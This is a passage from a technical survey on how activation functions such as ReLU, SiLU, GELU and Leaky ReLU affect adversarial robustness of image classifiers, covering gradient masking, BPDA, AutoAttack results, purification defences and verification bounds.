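Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced a more direct test, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Their main example was a defence that first passes the image through a function g with no useful derivative, such as one that rounds pixel values. If g changes the image only slightly, the attacker can run the defence as usual in the forward pass and treat g as the identity function in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is inexact, but over many attack steps it is good enough to find adversarial examples.

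*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the same substitution works for a layer inside the network. For an activation function, the attacker keeps the real outputs and replaces only the slope f′(x). Xie and colleagues did much the same in training when they gave ReLU the slope of Softplus.

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) argues that if the true gradient is informative, attacks using an approximate gradient should not beat attacks using the true one. In its test, ordinary PGD always found adversarial examples more easily than PGD with the approximate gradient, but the test covered only two images, a panda and a frog.

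Substituting the backward pass changed the order at the top of RobustBench. MeanSparse, an operator added to a trained network, removes small deviations of an internal feature from its average. Within that range its output is constant, so its slope is zero, like ReLU's for negative inputs. According to RobustBench, APGD with a substituted backward pass lowered the MeanSparse network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.28% to 73.10%. RobustBench reports a similar fall on CIFAR-100, from 44.78% to 42.25%. The network without MeanSparse scores 42.67% there under AutoAttack, so an apparent gain of 2.1 points became a loss of 0.4. Reported gains from activation functions are often no larger than this, and standard AutoAttack did not detect the problem on either dataset.

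Xie and colleagues also used the substitution to test finished ReLU networks, with a single attack step on ImageNet at 4/255.

| ReLU network | PGD-1, true slope | PGD-1, Softplus slope | PGD-200, true slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 16.9% | 12.9% | not reported |
| Adversarial training | 48.7% | 48.0% | 33.0% |

In both cases, the approximation produced a stronger attack than the true gradient, so by the criterion above ReLU masks its gradients slightly. A milder explanation is that the smooth slope only compensates for taking a single step, in which case the advantage should mostly disappear over many steps. The experiment can't confirm this because Xie and colleagues report the substitution only for PGD-1.

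If the effect persisted under longer attacks, PGD would be overestimating the robustness of ReLU networks, and the true gain from SiLU or GELU would be larger than the measured one. The effect is also small for the adversarially trained network, where the smooth slope lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, compared with 15.7 points for more attack steps.

### The SiLU network on ImageNet

SiLU's gain could be false only if PGD failed on the SiLU network, so Xie and colleagues tested that network with more PGD steps. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 48.7% under PGD-5, 43.7% under PGD-10, 42.7% under PGD-50 and 42.3% under PGD-200. Going from 50 to 200 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, so a longer run of the same attack would probably lower it little further.

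The results at larger budgets showed no sign of gradient masking either. Doubling the budget to 8/255 lowered robust accuracy by more than 25 points, and at 16/255 the attack fooled the network completely. This rules out the crudest kind of masking, in which the gradient is zero or random for many images. Xie and colleagues also plotted the loss around a randomly chosen image and found a much smoother surface for SiLU than for ReLU. The plot is weaker evidence because it shows one image and only two of the many directions an attacker could take.

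These checks all use the same kind of attack on the ImageNet network. None includes a query-based attack, transferred examples or a second loss function like the one in AutoAttack. Xie and colleagues did use AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but SiLU was worse than ReLU there, so that test can't confirm SiLU's gain on ImageNet.

Xie and colleagues released their networks so that others could test them. In the most useful follow-up, *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Bai, Mei and colleagues trained new networks with GELU instead of SiLU. Their study therefore tests whether a smooth activation helps on ImageNet, but not whether 42.3% is the right figure for the original network. Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille worked on both studies, so the confirmation isn't fully independent.

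### GELU under AutoAttack

Bai and colleagues examined whether transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, resist attacks better than convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. Transformers use GELU by default and ResNets use ReLU, so the usual comparison changes both the architecture and the activation. To separate the two, the team trained a ResNet-50 with each activation. They trained with single-step PGD at 4/255 and tested on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at the same perturbation budget.

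| Attack | ReLU | GELU | Gain from GELU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 66.77% | 67.38% | 0.61 |
| PGD-5 | 38.70% | 44.01% | 5.31 |
| PGD-10 | 34.19% | 40.98% | 6.79 |
| PGD-50 | 32.47% | 40.28% | 7.81 |
| PGD-100 | 32.26% | 40.27% | 8.01 |
| AutoAttack | 26.41% | 35.51% | 9.10 |

GELU's gain over ReLU grows with every increase in attack strength. Moving from PGD-100 to AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by 5.9 points for the ReLU network but only 4.8 for the GELU network. If GELU had only masked gradients, the gain should have shrunk, because AutoAttack's second loss function or Square Attack should have found many of the adversarial examples that PGD missed. This result is the best evidence that a smooth activation can produce a large, real gain in adversarial training.

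Sampling error can't explain a gap of nine points, because with 50,000 images the standard error of the difference is about 0.3. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain it either, given the standard deviation of 0.15 points that Peng and colleagues found for ReLU on ImageNet. (They also list Bai and colleagues' GELU network, with identical accuracies, so they appear to have copied the figures and not retested it.)

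AutoAttack would presumably also lower the robust accuracy of Xie and colleagues' SiLU network. A drop of the same five or six points would take it from 42.3% to around 37%. That figure is a guess, but the likely drop means the 42.3% is not directly comparable with results under AutoAttack.

GELU also brought ResNet-50 level with the similarly sized transformer DeiT-S, which scored 35.50% under AutoAttack. But robustness depends on the training recipe too. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with the ResNet's optimiser and without strong data augmentation, its accuracy under PGD-100 fell by 8.4 points, to 31.9%, although it still used GELU. A poor training recipe can therefore lower accuracy by as much as the change of activation raised it.

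Without adversarial training, GELU offered no protection at a budget of 4/255. DeiT-S, which uses GELU, and a ResNet-50 with ReLU both scored 0.0% under AutoAttack. At a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, DeiT-S scored 22.1% and the ResNet-50 scored 17.8%, but the models differ in architecture as well as activation, so the gap may not be due to GELU.

### When Leaky ReLU misleads the attacker

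Leaky ReLU can remove most of the information an attacker needs when the defence itself follows gradients. This may be unexpected, because a slope that is non-zero everywhere except at the kink seems unlikely to cause gradient masking. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) examined a gradient-following defence that tries to clean each image before passing it to an ordinary classifier.

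The cleaning relies on an energy-based model, a network that assigns every image u a number U(u), with low values for images that resemble its training data. The defence moves the image towards lower energy 1,500 times and adds a little random noise z each time:

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ − (η²/2) · ∇U(uₜ) + η · zₜ

Here η sets the size of the steps. To attack the whole defence, PGD has to differentiate through all of these steps. Each formula already contains a gradient, so the derivative of one step contains a second derivative:

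∂uₜ₊₁/∂uₜ = I − (η²/2) · H(uₜ)

where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of the energy with respect to the pixels. If the energy network uses Leaky ReLU and is otherwise linear, H is zero almost everywhere. Every step then has the derivative I, and so does the chain of 1,500 steps. The exact gradient is the same as the one BPDA would produce by treating the cleaning as if it did nothing.

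The gradient through the cleaning steps is misleading, as an example with one pixel shows. Suppose each step moves the pixel by 0.01 towards 0.5, and ignore the noise. Pixels that start at 0.6 and 0.7 both end up close to 0.5, so the starting value has almost no effect on the result. But a single step moves two pixels on the same side of 0.5 by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change and the derivative of the step is 1. By the chain rule, the derivative over all the steps is also 1, which wrongly implies that any change to the starting value survives the cleaning in full. An attacker who follows this gradient uses the perturbation budget on changes that the defence will erase.

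Du and colleagues therefore trained a second energy network with the same structure but with a smooth version of Leaky ReLU:

f(x) = 0.51x + 0.49√(x² + 0.0001) − 0.0049

The smoothed leaky ReLU's slope rises from 0.02 to 1, mostly between pre-activations of −0.02 and 0.02. Its second derivative at zero is 49, so the Hessian no longer vanishes. The evaluation used 510 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255. The attack averaged gradients over 20 random runs to reduce the effect of the noise, and the final accuracies use 50 cleaned copies of each image.

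| Activation in the energy network | Attacker's gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | cleaning treated as the identity | 53.50% |
| Smooth Leaky ReLU | cleaning treated as the identity | 55.10% |
| Smooth Leaky ReLU | exact, through all 1,500 steps | 6.08% |

All three rows use an adaptive step size. With a fixed step size, the attack that treats the cleaning as the identity left the smooth defence at 49.80%, still far above 6.08%. Computing an exact gradient through so many steps normally takes too much memory, and in Du and colleagues' test the standard method ran out of memory after 150 steps. They stored only the intermediate images and recomputed the rest during the backward pass, which roughly doubled the running time.

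The smooth network is a separately trained defence, so the table doesn't show directly that the Leaky ReLU defence is equally weak. But the two scored about the same under the weaker attack, so the Leaky ReLU defence's robustness is probably far below 53.50%. Du and colleagues could test this by attacking the Leaky ReLU defence with adversarial examples made against the smooth one. They could also keep Leaky ReLU in the defence and use the smooth function's second derivative only in the attacker's backward pass.

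The missing second derivative is a better explanation than the second one Du and colleagues give, that gradients become very small after several layers of Leaky ReLU. At their negative slope of 0.05, a path through five inactive units would shrink a gradient to about 3 × 10⁻⁷ of its size. But the smooth version has a slope of only 0.02 for strongly negative inputs, which would shrink gradients on the same path even more, and the attack on it still succeeded.

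None of this casts doubt on ordinary Leaky ReLU classifiers, because attacking them takes only first derivatives, which exist nearly everywhere. A smooth activation does not guarantee a sound test either. Du and colleagues also attacked an image-cleaning diffusion model that uses SiLU, a smooth activation. Its robust accuracy was 70.64% in an earlier evaluation with approximate gradients, but 42.75% with the exact gradient on their subset of images.

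### The gains by study and attack

The table below gives each activation's gain over ReLU, in percentage points, for adversarially trained networks. A dash means the study has no comparable result.

| Study | Dataset and network | Test attack | Leaky ReLU | PReLU | SiLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | PGD-200, 4/255 | – | – | +9.3 | +5.7 to +9.3 |
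| Bai and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | – | – | – | +9.1 |
| Peng and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | PGD-10, 4/255 | – | −0.2 | +3.5 | – |
| Xie and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | – | – | negative | +0.7 |
| Yu, Su and Zhu | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | −0.1 | – | −3.3 | +0.3 |
| Dai and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, 0.031 | – | −1.1 | +2.2 | – |
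| Dai and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | AutoAttack, 0.031 | – | −2.4 | +1.5 | – |
| Dai and colleagues | The same with synthetic images | AutoAttack, 0.031 | – | −0.5 | −4.2 | – |
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | APGD and MultiTargeted, 8/255 | +0.2 | – | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Gowal and colleagues | The same with extra photographs | APGD and MultiTargeted, 8/255 | +0.1 | – | +1.1 | +1.0 |
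| Singla and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, early stopping | PGD-20, 8/255 | – | – | −1.7 | −0.9 |
| Singla and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, early stopping | PGD-20, 8/255 | – | – | −0.1 | +0.4 |

The strength of the test attack does not explain why some gains are large and others small. GELU gained 9.1 points under AutoAttack on ImageNet but 0.3 to 0.7 points under the same attack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. SiLU's gains and losses on CIFAR-10 also appear under strong attacks, so they reflect real differences between the trained networks, whatever caused them.

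All three ImageNet studies trained against a single-step attack, which might favour smooth activations. But Xie and colleagues also used single-step training on CIFAR-10, where GELU gained only 0.7 points and SiLU did worse than ReLU. Single-step training is therefore not enough to produce a large gain, though it could still be necessary. Training ReLU and GELU networks on ImageNet against multi-step PGD, and testing both with AutoAttack, would help show whether it is.

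Leaky ReLU and PReLU showed no large gain over ReLU that a stronger attack could remove. Leaky ReLU with an ordinary small slope stayed within 0.2 points of ReLU, and PReLU was behind ReLU in every row that includes it. In Yu, Su and Zhu's experiments, Swish with the higher sharpness of β = 14 kept a gain of 3.4 points under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, so simple gradient masking is unlikely to explain that gain, but nobody has reported testing it with a substituted slope.

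### Activations in the leading networks

RobustBench's tables have no column for the activation function, so the leaderboard doesn't offer a quick way to find the best one. According to Bunzel, its entries list clean and robust accuracy, architecture, publication and the use of additional data. A reader has to consult a network's paper or code to learn which activation it uses.

The networks with a documented activation don't all use the same kind. The PSSiLU network of Dai and colleagues was once the best in its category. Huang and colleagues used ReLU and reported 61.10% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, then the highest on CIFAR-10 without additional data. ReLU evidently didn't prevent a leading result in 2022, but both records are old, and neither shows what the current leaders use.

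Even a complete list of activations would be weak evidence of their effect. If the CIFAR-10 leader, with its 300 million synthetic training images, used SiLU, its rank would show only that a SiLU network can come first. A ReLU network with the same size, data and training might do better or worse, and training one to find out would be very expensive.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the ranks of several other networks, which show how much depends on training. Two networks with the same architecture, WRN-70-16, rank 5th and 43rd on CIFAR-10, while a much smaller WRN-28-10 ranks 9th.

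### Bounds that cover every attack

A network that withstands every attack tried so far may still fail against a better one. Formal verification tries to prove that no change within the budget can alter the prediction. The share of test images for which it succeeds is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound. RobustBench focuses on accuracy under attack, so its rankings are a poor guide to how much robustness can be proved.

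A simple verifier starts with the range of each pixel and calculates a range for every pre-activation and output, layer by layer. The activation determines how each range changes:

| Function | Output range for x from −3 to −1 | Output range for x from −1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.50 |
| Leaky ReLU, k = 0.01 | −0.03 to −0.01 | −0.01 to 0.50 |
| PReLU, k = 0.25 | −0.75 to −0.25 | −0.25 to 0.50 |
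| SiLU | −0.28 to −0.14 | −0.27 to 0.31 |
| GELU | −0.16 to 0.00 | −0.17 to 0.35 |

For ReLU, Leaky ReLU and PReLU with a positive slope, the two ends of the input range give the two ends of the output range. SiLU and GELU need an extra check because their lowest output can fall inside the input range. Between −1 and 0.5, GELU's lowest output is −0.17 at x = −0.75, below its output at either end. A verifier that evaluated only the ends would miss this minimum, and its proof would be invalid.

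More precise verifiers enclose each activation between straight lines, which preserves some of the relationship between input and output. ReLU, Leaky ReLU and PReLU are already straight on either side of zero, so they need an approximation only when the range of x includes zero. For a range from −l to r, the upper line then lies above the true function by at most

(1 − k) · l · r/(l + r)

For x from −1 to 0.5, this error is 0.33 for ReLU and 0.25 for PReLU with k = 0.25. A larger k therefore makes this bound more precise, although it widened the simple output range in the table. The verifier can remove the error by treating negative and positive pre-activations as separate cases, but 20 such units can require checking up to 1,048,576 combinations. SiLU and GELU are curved throughout, so splitting the range reduces the error but never removes it.

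Smoothness can help with other guarantees. Xie and colleagues cite theoretical work in which smooth replacements for ReLU made it feasible to compute a bound on robustness to shifts in the whole data distribution. For changes to individual images, the trained weights affect the width of every range, so we can't tell from the activation formulas alone which activation allows the most proofs. Finding out would require comparing networks trained for verification, with the same budget and verifier.
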